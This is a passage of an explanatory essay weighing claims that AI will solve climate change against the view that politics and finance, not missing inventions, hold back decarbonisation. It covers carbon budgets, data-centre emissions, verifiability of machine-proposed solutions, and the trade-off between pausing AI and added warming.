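# AI as a solution to climate change, and whether people must understand the solutions machines give them

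## The climate problem, the kinds of AI, and what it means to understand a solution

Climate change is the long-term warming of the planet and the resulting changes in rainfall, ice and sea level. People cause it, mainly by burning coal, oil and gas, which releases carbon dioxide (CO2), a gas that traps heat. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as forecasting, designing or planning. Some leaders of technology companies say that AI will solve climate change once it is capable enough. Some critics reply that the world already has most of the technology it needs but lacks the political will to use it. Others point to the emissions from the data centres that run AI, and still others object to acting on answers that people cannot understand or check.

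The two sides often talk past each other, because "solving climate change", "AI" and "understanding" can each mean several things.

### Why warming stops only near net zero

A good part of the CO2 people emit this year will still be in the air centuries from now, whereas most air pollution clears soon after its source shuts down. Temperature therefore follows the total CO2 people have ever emitted, and a single year's emissions matter only as an addition to that total.

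The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has put a number on the relationship. In its 2021 assessment Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Summary for Policymakers*, gave a best estimate of 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes (Gt) of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. As a formula:

warming from CO2 (°C) ≈ 0.45 × total CO2 emitted (Gt) ÷ 1,000

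People emitted about 2,390 Gt between 1850 and 2019, for which the formula gives roughly 1.08°C of warming. The IPCC's best estimate of human-caused warming for 2010–2019 was 1.07°C. The two figures are this close partly by luck, because methane and other gases have added warming that the formula leaves out, while aerosols (fine particles, many of them from burning fuel, that mostly reflect sunlight) have offset some of the warming.

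Each added tonne of CO2 traps slightly less heat than the one before. But more of each later tonne stays in the air, because oceans and land, which have so far absorbed about 56% of each year's CO2, take up a smaller share as the gas builds up. These two effects roughly balance, which keeps the relationship close to a straight line. Scientists still argue about part of the explanation, but their argument does not cast doubt on the relationship itself. The IPCC's assessment repeated a further explanation, that the ocean carries heat and carbon downwards by similar processes. *What explains the proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions?* reports evidence against this from five climate models that simulated a sudden jump in CO2, in which the flows of heat and of carbon into the ocean developed very differently.

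If people stopped emitting CO2 altogether, two slow processes would continue. The ocean would keep warming towards balance with the air above it, which would raise surface temperature, and oceans and land would keep absorbing CO2 from the air, which would lower it. These effects roughly cancel, so warming would more or less stop (Hausfather, 2021, *Will global warming 'stop' as soon as net-zero emissions are reached?*). Allan and colleagues put the uncertainty about the climate's response after that point at 420 Gt of CO2 in either direction, or about 0.2°C by the formula above.

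At net zero, people add no more greenhouse gas to the air than they remove. Net zero for CO2 alone would keep the warming caused by CO2 constant. Net zero for all greenhouse gases together would lower the temperature, because the warming effect of short-lived gases such as methane fades. The Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* describes an estimate by Nathaniel Tarshish of Harvard and his co-authors that the temperature would fall by at least 0.6°C over the following centuries if the world stayed at net zero.

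Removal currently offsets very little of the CO2 that people emit. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, published in November 2026, new removal methods, which don't include planting trees, each year offset less than 30 minutes' worth of fossil emissions. New forests offset about half of the emissions from permanent deforestation. For now, reaching net zero means cutting emissions almost to zero.

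How far away that is depends a little on what one counts. The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *AI and climate change* gives about 35 Gt of CO2 for 2024, from burning fuel only. The Global Carbon Project projects 43.3 Gt for 2026, with 38.2 Gt from fossil sources and 5.1 Gt from changes in land use such as deforestation. The widest count adds methane, nitrous oxide and industrial gases. Its unit is GtCO2e, a billion tonnes of greenhouse gas counted as the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) reports emissions of 56.8 GtCO2e in 2024 on this count.

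CO2 emissions of 43.3 Gt a year add about 0.2°C of warming per decade. Halving them would halve that rate, but warming would continue. Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming is rising faster than CO2 alone would cause, by 0.27°C per decade, partly because cleaner air has weakened the cooling from aerosols.

Two figures for the present level of warming are easily confused: the measured temperature of a given year, which includes natural swings, and an estimate of human-caused warming, which excludes them. *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026), from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, reports that January to September 2026 was about 1.47°C warmer than the average for 1850–1900. El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, has since pushed the measured figure up. Citing the European Union's Copernicus service, *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*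 (Pan, 2026) puts October at 1.75°C and the chance that 2026 as a whole will exceed 1.5°C at more than 99%. Forster and colleagues put human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and expect it to reach 1.5°C around 2030.

That threshold matters because governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to try to hold long-term warming to 1.5°C. The same arithmetic gives the amount of CO2 that people can still emit before reaching it. Forster and colleagues start from average human-caused warming of 1.24°C for 2016–2025 and allow 0.10°C for future warming from other gases and aerosols. This leaves 0.16°C, or about 360 Gt at 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt. They then subtract some 220 Gt, nearly all of it CO2 already emitted by the end of 2025, which leaves about 130 Gt for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. The Global Carbon Project gives 150 Gt. The difference between the estimates is small, since the amount left could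 be about 200 Gt higher or lower depending on how successfully people cut the other gases. Either figure is less than four years of present emissions. A technology not yet invented will almost certainly come too late for the 1.5°C limit, though it could still affect how far temperature rises past the limit and when it levels off.

### The work to be done

Reaching net zero, and living with the warming that comes before it, involves three kinds of work.

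People need to know how hot a region will get, where a storm will strike, and how much power the wind will supply tomorrow. A machine trained on decades of past weather can forecast a storm's path within minutes. This gives a city more time to prepare, which saves lives, but it does not remove any CO2.

They also need to invent clean technology that is cheaper than what it replaces. For example, a machine could sort through a very large number of candidate battery materials and pick out a few for chemists to make and test. IEA's *Artificial intelligence* notes that new energy technologies often take decades to get from idea to market, and many of the problems along the way suit AI because they involve complex designs, competing requirements and plentiful data.

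Then somebody has to decide on the technology, pay for it and build it, and AI can help with this too. The IEA estimates that existing AI applications could unlock 175 gigawatts of electricity transmission capacity if the power sector adopted them widely. But the agency currently sees no momentum towards wide adoption of AI across the energy system. The obstacles it lists include poor access to data, missing skills, regulation and social resistance. AI can work out the best route for a power line, for example, but landowners, regulators and voters still have to accept it.

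The three kinds of work overlap in practice, since engineers learn how to make things cheaper by building many of them. But success in one is weak evidence about the others, so it is worth asking which kind any claim about AI and climate concerns.

### The kinds of AI

The same care is needed with the word "AI", which covers at least three different things in this debate.

Some AI models do only one task. A weather model predicts a later state of the atmosphere from the present one, and it cannot write a letter or design a battery. Such models have been in use for years, and people can check their results against what happened.

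General language models learn from enormous amounts of text and can attempt almost any task a user can describe. Given tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, they can act as agents, pursuing a goal through many steps with little supervision. An agent might read the literature on a material, write and run a simulation of it, and report the result.

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The boldest claims about AI and climate are usually about superintelligence, but most of the available evidence concerns the other two kinds of AI. For example, the IEA's estimate of how much AI could cut emissions covers existing applications and explicitly excludes breakthroughs.

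The strongest systems of late 2026 are general models. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. The best score had been about 5% in July 2025, before the set was corrected. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR's tests are not reliable for longer tasks. AI agents have done less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues set agents to work on the questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both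 results. Forecasts of what comes next are decades apart, though they concern different events and so are not strictly comparable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance at roughly 60% that an AI will build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported in May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a median expert date of 2050 for AI that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that such AI arrives this century. Clark's company sells the technology, while the Institute has said that its median expert seems to be underestimating progress.

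### What it means to understand a solution

When critics say that people should not act on what they do not understand, they may mean that people should first understand how the machine works, understand why its solution works, or know that its solution works.

Aspirin shows that people can know a drug works without knowing why. The German company Bayer began selling it in 1899, and doctors soon had ample evidence that it relieved pain and fever at a risk most patients could accept. Nobody could say how it worked until 1971, when the British pharmacologist John Vane explained much of it by showing that aspirin blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances that play a part in pain and inflammation.

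If a neural network had proposed the molecule, we would also have to ask how the network chose it. A large network reaches its output through calculations on billions of numbers, and nobody can fully trace why it made a particular choice. A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output in the detail they need. Even if the network was opaque, doctors could still have tested the drug, and Vane could still have explained the drug. Conversely, an engineer could follow every step of a simple program and still not know whether the drug it recommends is any good.

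A solution is verifiable if people can show that it works, whether or not they can say why. It is comprehensible if they can say why it works and when it would fail. Aspirin was verifiable long before it was comprehensible, and people came to understand it by degrees. Vane's discovery helped to explain why the drug can damage the stomach, since prostaglandins protect the stomach lining. But researchers did not foresee from it that aspirin might be linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children. Investigators made that link around 1980 by comparing children who fell ill with children who did not. The rule of 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt is somewhat similar, in that climate scientists rely on it with good reason but still argue about part of the explanation.

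How easily people can verify a solution varies with the kind of work. Forecasters can check today's forecast against tomorrow's weather, and a laboratory can charge and discharge a new battery thousands of times before anyone sells it. A fifty-year plan for a country's energy system is much harder to verify, because the country can carry it out only once and won't see the result until the money is spent. People disagree mostly over cases like this about whether proof that a solution works is enough, or whether they must also know why it works.

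Three more terms describe what can happen to people who use such machines, even when the machines give good answers. Deskilling is losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Dependence is relying on a system that people could not stop using without serious loss, because they keep no working alternative. It can arise even when operators fully understand the system.

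## The case for turning AI on climate change

Technology executives who say that AI will solve climate change rarely explain how. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* that AI would eventually make astounding triumphs commonplace. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's CEO vision of humanity's AI-powered glorious future* listed his examples in its headline as "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all of physics".

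At a conference on AI and energy in Washington in October 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. Others name technologies that AI might help develop. According to Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026), a critical essay by Noah Gordon, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has wondered whether AI might deliver the "perfect battery". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes for carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat, and the investor Reid Hoffman hopes for help with fusion power.

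In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that the world would use "a lot more fossil fuel" in four or five years' time. He also said that it had never been better prepared to move to sustainable energy, whether solar, nuclear, hydro or something else. He advised anyone who wanted a sustainable future to "lean into AI". TechRadar's *8 wild quotes from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's latest interview* reproduces passages in which he compared AI to surgery, which has to hurt patients to save them. He also complained that "angst" about fossil fuels had kept the United States from producing enough energy, so he was not only defending a climate policy.

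### The argument in steps

Nobody in this group has set the case out in full, but their statements fit together into an argument with four premises:

1. Clean technology is still too expensive or too unfinished to replace everything that emits greenhouse gas.
2. The main thing holding it back is a shortage of intelligence, meaning the skilled thought that goes into research and design.
3. AI will supply far more of that intelligence than people can.
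4. The emissions from building and running AI are small beside the emissions it will prevent.

Some clean technologies are closer to finished than others. Solar panels are cheap and mass-produced, but nobody yet sells clean cement or clean long-haul flights at the price of the ordinary kind. Carbon removal is even further behind. Gordon notes that in the models the IPCC uses, removal grows about a thousandfold in two or three decades. Critics who see political will as the problem reply that the world could cut most of its emissions with existing technology.

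It is harder to judge whether intelligence is the scarce input. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei asked how much faster work would go if the people doing it were smarter and nothing else changed. He called this the marginal return to intelligence. The return is low where something else limits progress, such as slow experiments, missing data, laws and habits, or the limits of physics. Choosing which battery material to test next probably has a high return. Finding out whether the battery lasts fifteen years has a lower return, though a clever tester may find a shortcut, and getting permission for a power line may have a lower return still. Amodei expected AI to find ways around some of these limits in time. But he was writing mainly about biology, where he thought AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten, and he wrote only a few lines about climate.

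The best-known evidence that AI can supply scientific intelligence also comes from biology. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, and researchers could check its predictions against unpublished structures. Few climate problems offer as much data or such a clear test. For example, there are no records of thousands of working fusion power stations for a machine to learn from. A superintelligence might not need them, and Gordon concedes that people would struggle to predict what such a machine could achieve. A breakthrough therefore can't be ruled out, but this uncertainty doesn't justify expecting one by a particular date.

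Altman and Huang have a stronger case on emissions than many critics allow. The IEA projects that data centres will cause around 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, about 1% of the roughly 35 Gt of CO2 the world now emits each year from burning fuel. If AI brought the whole decline to net zero forward by one day, it would save one day of present emissions, or about 0.1 Gt. Bringing it forward by less than four days could therefore make up for a year of data-centre emissions at the 2035 level. Even a small chance of a large breakthrough looks worth those emissions.

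But the sum compares a nearly certain harm with a benefit that exists only if the other premises hold. It also counts all data centres as part of the climate effort, though most of their work has nothing to do with climate. The IEA lists video generation among the new uses that can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. One could accept the arithmetic and still question whether the search for better batteries requires so much video generation. AI companies could answer that ordinary customers pay for the models that scientists use. In a 2025 interview for Columbia Energy Exchange, *Jensen Huang the Power of Intelligence Infrastructure*, Huang also argued that AI needs a lot of energy but can reduce the energy that its users consume.

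People hoped that a later invention would solve most of the climate problem long before today's AI. Gordon compares Huang's promises to the early climate economics of William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel Prize for his work. Nordhaus built DICE, an integrated assessment model, which links the economy, emissions, warming and climate damage in one set of equations. The 2013 version assumed a "backstop technology" that could replace all fossil fuels, at a cost that started high and fell over time. DICE also discounted the future, so later harm counted for less. At a discount rate of 4% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $2 today. Both assumptions make waiting look cheaper. The AI companies at least offer a testable reason to expect a backstop, while Nordhaus did not have to say where his would come from.

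### The modest form

A more modest claim is that existing AI, without superintelligence, could cut emissions or prepare people for warming if enough organisations used it for well-defined tasks. In 2019 David Rolnick and 21 co-authors, including Hassabis, made the first thorough case for this claim in *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*. (Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data.) They described problems suited to the technique in 13 areas, including electricity, transport, farming, climate prediction and finance. For instance, a grid operator with a better forecast of wind and sunshine can keep fewer fossil-fuelled plants on standby. They marked some ideas as especially promising and others as long-term or uncertain, and they warned that machine learning would not solve climate change by itself.

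The paper is now mainly of historical interest, because it came out before general language models were much use to anyone. *Green and intelligent* (2025), by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues, is more recent. It names five areas in which AI could help:

- running complex systems, such as power grids and transport networks
- discovering new technology and using resources more efficiently
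- encouraging people to change their behaviour
- modelling the climate and the effects of policies
- adapting to warming and coping with its damage

Among the examples Gordon takes from Stern's team are better weather forecasts, more efficient solar and wind power, and cheaper alternatives to meat.

The investor Andrew Beebe gives another example in Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026). In 2024 Google ran a 17-week trial on 2,400 American Airlines flights across the Atlantic to study contrails, the thin clouds that form behind aircraft and, on balance, trap heat. A pilot can often avoid making a contrail by flying a little higher or lower, and satellite pictures can show whether one formed. The task is narrow, the airline can compare some flights with others, and the work doesn't require a machine more intelligent than people.

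The two forms of the case differ on what the world lacks. On the modest view, it lacks adoption of AI. In an IEA survey of energy companies, the largest barrier to using more AI was a shortage of digital skills. Access to data is another barrier, since open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. Building a larger model would not by itself remove either barrier. The agency estimates that if the barriers were removed, well-documented uses of AI could save energy equal to 3% of the world's final consumption by 2035. Those savings are worth having, but the world would still be nearly as far from net zero.

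The strong view is that the world lacks the inventions it needs, and that building more capable AI is the way to get them. A successful contrail trial is not evidence for this view, and a failure to invent cheap fusion would not be evidence that AI can't improve wind forecasts. The two views can also lead to opposite policies. Someone who holds only the modest view can want every grid operator to use existing AI and still want companies to slow the development of more capable systems.

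### Whether data centres pay for clean power

Some supporters of AI say it will benefit the climate even before any breakthrough, because data centres will pay for clean power that others cannot afford. Ted Nordhaus made this argument in the Hindustan Times in September 2026. He is president of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours technological solutions to environmental problems.

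He starts from the cost of the chips. They make up half or more of the cost of a large data centre and lose most of their value within a few years, so every idle hour is expensive. As a rough illustration, a data centre drawing 1 gigawatt might cost $50 billion, half of it for chips that last five years. The chips would lose $5 billion of value a year whether they ran or not, while a year's electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour would cost about $0.5 billion. If the operator paid twice that price for power that never failed, the extra $0.5 billion would equal what the chips lose in five to six weeks, whereas a steelworks that paid double for electricity might have to close.

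New kinds of power station need customers such as data centres, because the first few plants of a new design are expensive and get cheaper only if somebody keeps ordering more. Nordhaus points out that the United States built most of its nuclear plants while electricity demand was growing quickly, and that growing grids in China, India and elsewhere helped spread solar, wind and batteries around the world. He expects data centres to do the same for advanced nuclear reactors, geothermal power and gas plants that capture their carbon.

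Money is certainly available. Beebe cites estimates that the world will spend $7 trillion on data centres by 2030 and that 15% to 20% of such spending goes on power, which would be $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion.

Some of the IEA's 2026 findings support Nordhaus. The share prices of some nuclear companies and energy start-ups now move more closely with AI, a sign that investors expect data centres to buy what those companies sell. One data-centre operator has signed an agreement for the largest battery project by energy capacity, four times the size of the previous record. The agency thinks the deal will help bring long-duration storage to market. It also expects data centres to install 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, which could help steady the grid if operators had a reason to share them.

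However, a contract is weaker evidence than a finished plant. Under a power purchase agreement, a buyer promises to take a plant's electricity for years at an agreed price, and the developer can borrow against that promise. If the developer would have built the plant anyway, the contract only decides who may claim the clean power. A company can also match its yearly consumption with solar contracts and still run on gas every night.

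The same reasoning about idle chips also applies to gas. If five or six weeks of delay cost an operator as much as doubling its electricity price for a year, it will want whatever power comes soonest. Developers in the United States who face long waits for a grid connection are planning gas plants at their data centres. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Its satellite tracking shows that about a fifth of the American projects have begun clearing land or building. The rest may never be built, partly because turbines are scarce. Orders worldwide rose by 70% in 2025. On-site gas is also wasteful, because a plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre's demand to match swings in that demand without failing.

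Nordhaus accepts that companies are building a lot of gas plants, but says nothing else available today is reliable enough. He expects the shortage of new plants and rising gas prices to push companies towards cleaner sources. Google's record gives some reason to doubt this. Beebe says Google has worked harder than its peers to find clean power, but its emissions in 2024 were more than 50% higher than five years earlier, and it is working with a developer on a nearly one-gigawatt gas plant in Texas.

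The claim therefore holds best for a few young technologies that need a rich first customer. It does not hold for the whole energy system, because the IEA concludes from its study of share prices that AI's demand is too small to lift the entire sector. The claim also depends on the boom lasting. Nvidia has invested generously in energy and climate companies, but Heatmap's *Under Huang, Nvidia Became a Major Electricity Tech Backer* (2026) warned in November that the money may be running out. If spending on AI fell sharply, a half-developed reactor design could lose its only customer, while a finished gas plant could keep selling electricity to other buyers for decades. It would help to know how many clean plants are completed with data-centre money that no other buyer would have provided, and whether the tenth plant of each design costs much less than the first.

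### Whether climate change is a reason to hurry

Schmidt's bet implies that holding AI back harms the climate. But many researchers think very capable AI has dangers of its own, including that people could lose control of it. If they are right, rushing to develop AI to fight climate change could leave people less prepared for those dangers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. One example is the risk that a large asteroid strikes before people can deflect it. A step risk comes from making a transition and depends mostly on how well people handle it. Bostrom's example was crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

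Climate change is mostly like a state risk, because each year of emissions adds to the warming. The arrival of superintelligence would be a step risk. Bostrom also saw that the order of events can matter. A safe superintelligence could help with other dangers, but solving them first would do little to make superintelligence safe. This favours developing AI early if the transition must happen anyway and waiting would not make it safer. If the extra time would let researchers learn to control the machines, that benefit has to be weighed against the added warming in the meantime.

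If AI could end CO2 emissions from fuel at once but arrived a year late, people would emit another 35 Gt, and at 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt the planet would warm by an extra 0.016°C. The extra warming would be the same if emissions stayed level until AI arrived and then fell to zero over thirty years, because a year's delay would start the whole decline a year later and so add one year of present emissions.

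Other assumptions do change the figure:

| Assumption about one year's delay | Extra warming |
|---|---|
| AI would end CO2 from fuel (35 Gt a year) | 0.016°C |
| AI would end all CO2, including from land use (43.3 Gt a year) | 0.019°C |
| The same, with warming per tonne at the top of the IPCC's likely range | 0.027°C |
| AI would end CO2 from fuel, but a one-year pause sets it back three years | 0.047°C |
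| AI would cut CO2 from fuel by only a tenth | 0.0016°C |

A year's pause would also do more harm if emissions were still rising when AI arrived, if companies used the extra year to build coal plants that nobody would later close, or if the added warming helped push an ice sheet past a point of no return. It would do less harm if emissions were going to fall anyway. People could keep using today's weather models and grid software during a pause, so it would not delay the modest benefits of AI.

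Even a few hundredths of a degree of warming can do a great deal of harm. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of CO2 causes about $190 of damage, spread over many years. At that rate, 35 Gt of CO2 would cause nearly $7 trillion of damage, or about 6% of the world's annual economic output, so anyone who proposes a delay should be able to say what it would achieve.

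Delaying AI by a year might be worth the climate damage even if it made an AI catastrophe only slightly less likely. Suppose that such a catastrophe would cost the world a hundred years of output, which is a low figure for anything close to human extinction. The delay would then make up for its climate damage if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.06 of a percentage point. This crude calculation leaves out other benefits that people would have to wait for, such as new medicines, and assumes that somebody uses the year well. If careful companies paused while careless ones carried on, the world could suffer the climate damage and end up in more danger from AI.

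Amodei hopes for clean energy and carbon removal, but in September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A delay of a year or two would add between 0.016°C and 0.032°C of warming on the first assumption in the table. Huang disagrees with such calls, mainly because he doubts the danger. TechRadar reports that he called it "irresponsible" of the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to put the chance that AI ends society at 10%, and said that the number had no basis in science. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that in the same interview he also said a laboratory that cannot control its models should not release them, and that he supported outside auditors. So he would accept delaying a product that its makers could not control, even if it might help the climate.

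## The case that climate change does not wait on better answers

Alex Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, thinks people have had the answers to climate change for years. Those who want to speed up AI for the sake of the climate assume that a more capable machine would find answers people lack. In his essay *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* (2026), Friedman imagines the first conversation between people and a superintelligence in 2035, after $15 trillion of investment.

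The people ask how to live longer and more prosperous lives, and the machine tells them to stop emitting greenhouse gas. When they ask how, it says that they have had the plan since the early 2020s and that it takes more than $6 trillion of investment a year. "I am simply reading your own research back to you," it says. When they ask how to start, it replies that starting has become harder because they burned more fossil fuel to power its data centres, hid the debts they took on to pay for them, and let years pass while the planet warmed.

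Friedman concludes that technology companies mistake a "willpower problem" for an information problem. But he wrote the machine's lines himself, so the dialogue can't show that a superintelligence would have nothing to add. The machine also never answers the last question, and explains why starting is harder instead. People short of willpower might have more use for advice on getting a carbon tax through the US Senate. Friedman wants a carbon tax and a modern national grid, and admits that American politics makes both difficult. His evidence that they are possible comes from abroad: Singapore taxes carbon, China has extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, and Uruguay's grid runs almost entirely on renewable power.

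By his figures, the $15 trillion for AI could instead have paid for only two and a half years of the work, at $6 trillion a year.

He overstates the physics when he compares warming beyond the carbon budget to a runaway train that even fusion power could not stop. Even if emissions exceeded the budget for 1.5°C, temperature would still roughly level off once they reached net zero. Some parts of the climate system do have tipping points, beyond which a change continues even if the warming stops. Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, estimated that the West Antarctic ice sheet would pass one at about 1.5°C, with a range of 1°C to 3°C. The ice would then take around 2,000 years to disappear, and at least 500. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points*, also stresses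 how slow the melting would be. A late invention could therefore still limit warming and help coastal cities prepare, though it might not save the ice sheet.

### Who pays, who may build and who loses

The journalist James Temple (2024) made a more practical version of the argument in MIT Technology Review, within days of Altman's promise to fix the climate. He pointed out that nuclear plants, solar farms, wind turbines and batteries could already clean up the power sector, yet fossil fuels still generated 60% of American electricity. He granted that some clean products, such as fertiliser, were not yet competitive, but blamed most of the delay on sunk costs, obstacles to development and inertia.

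On this view, inventions can still help, but most of the present delay comes from disputes over who should pay, from people who refuse permission to build, and from businesses and workers who would lose from the change. A better design does not by itself settle any of these disputes.

Sunk costs matter because the owner of a working coal plant has already paid to build it, so they compare the full cost of a new solar farm with only the old plant's fuel and upkeep. Suppose power costs $40 per megawatt-hour from a new solar farm, $80 from a new coal plant and $30 from the old one. Nobody would build the new coal plant, but the old one would stay open unless a government taxed it, ordered it to close or paid the owner to close it.

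Noah Gordon notes in a Jacobin essay that carbon removal benefits everybody but does not make anyone any money. Even if AI cut the cost to $100 a tonne, far below today's price for machines that filter CO2 from the air, removing 10 Gt a year would cost $1 trillion, or nearly 1% of the world's economic output, and every country would be better off if the others paid. Gordon also suspects that competition keeps even well-meaning AI companies from slowing down. According to the essay's subtitle, a climate solution from AI would require public control of the technology. Public ownership has not produced a climate solution in energy, where governments own many of the companies that stand to lose from one, including those that produce more than half of the world's oil.

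Dotson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change*, cites the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the recovery of the ozone layer as proof that governments can do hard things once they commit to them. Dotson models energy systems at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group. His first two examples are weak comparisons, because the American government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon landing, and no industry had to close to make way for them. The ozone treaty of 1987 did threaten an industry, but DuPont, the largest maker of the harmful chemicals, came to support limits once it expected to be able to sell substitutes. The ozone example therefore also supports the hope that inventions will reduce opposition.

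### Which obstacles more intelligence could ease

A new power plant in the United States has to wait while the grid operator studies whether the lines can carry its output. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,300 gigawatts of plants and batteries in these queues at the end of 2024, nearly twice the capacity of all the country's operating power plants. Some of the applications were speculative, but plants that opened in recent years typically took more than four years to go from application to operation. AI could speed up the calculations, and PJM, the largest American grid operator, began working with Google in 2025 on tools to do so.

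However, the study often ends with a bill for new lines. Developers who don't want to pay it drop out, and the operator may then have to redo the studies for the projects behind theirs. Only 13% of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024. In 2025 Britain's grid operator changed the rule for its own queue. It began giving priority to projects that were ready and that the country needed, rather than to those that had applied first.

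Permits are harder for a machine to speed up. SunZia, a 550-mile line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 17 years to go from proposal to construction. An AI might draft the environmental assessments for such a line in a day. It might also find a route that avoids a missile range, which would have helped SunZia, because the military objected to an early route. But Native American tribes also sued over the line's path through a valley that matters to them. A court or a government has to weigh that valley against the power line, and people would object if a machine made that decision.

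A shortage of ideas explains even less about why carbon pricing remains weak. Economists have recommended carbon prices for decades, yet the World Bank found in 2025 that they covered only 28% of the world's emissions, at an average of about $19 a tonne. That is a tenth of the $190 of damage that the US Environmental Protection Agency attributes to each tonne. Canada introduced a carbon charge on fuel in 2019 and returned most of the money to households as a rebate. Mildenberger and colleagues (2022), in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*, surveyed Canadians before and after the charge began and found that many underestimated their rebate. Telling people the true amount did not raise support, and may have lowered it among Conservative voters. The government dropped the charge on consumers in 2025. The survey result is good evidence for Friedman's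 view, though only from one country and one kind of message.

In poor countries the main obstacle is often the cost of finance. According to the IEA, finance for a large solar farm costs more than twice as much in developing economies as in rich ones. Nearly all the cost of solar power comes at the start, so the total depends heavily on the interest rate. For a plant that costs $700 per kilowatt, runs for 25 years and produces a fifth of its theoretical maximum, construction works out at about $28 per megawatt-hour if investors require 5% a year, and about $51 if they require 12%.

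AI could help a bank estimate the risk more accurately. But much of the risk is real, because the local currency may fall or the state power company may not pay its bills. Guarantees from richer countries would lower the rate, but those countries have been slow to offer enough of them. An invention that cut the cost of building the plant by 44% would make its power as cheap at a rate of 12% as it is now at 5%, even if no government did anything.

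### Cheaper technology and what voters accept

Temple concedes this point when he writes that cheaper alternatives make hard choices "more politically palatable". Solar power is the best example. The cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Households and factories in Pakistan didn't need to care about the climate or agree with one another to buy solar panels. The country imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, mostly because these buyers wanted to escape an expensive and unreliable grid.

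In Texas, where few politicians campaign on climate change, solar and wind companies now pay landowners and local governments a good deal of money. In 2025 the state senate passed three bills that would have made it harder to build renewable power or run a grid on it, but none passed the lower house. Later that year Congress cut short the national tax credits for wind and solar. Low prices do not always protect these technologies from hostile policy, but they give more people a reason to resist it.

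But solar power became cheap partly because governments were willing to pay for it while it was expensive. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and China later backed the factories that supplied the world. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) calculates how much each change in the design and manufacture of panels contributed to the fall in their cost between 1980 and 2012. It attributes about 60% of the fall to policies that expanded the market. Researchers improved the cells, and subsidies for customers gave manufacturers a reason to build bigger factories. If Friedman means that technology cannot create willpower, this history is evidence against his view. It is also evidence against Altman's view if he means that a clever design is enough.

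Cheap solar panels can also leave some people worse off. As customers in Pakistan left the grid, fewer remained to pay for the power plants that the government had already contracted. If an AI designed even cheaper panels, the dispute over who pays for those plants would get worse before it got better, and the plants' owners would have good reason to lobby against the panels.

### Whether promised technology delays action

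Cheap technology would do less good if people stopped cutting emissions while they waited for it. Dotson compares two futures for the United States that both end at zero emissions. In one, the country starts cutting now and reaches zero in 2050. In the other, it waits until AI leads to a breakthrough and then cuts very quickly, and its total emissions are more than four times as large.

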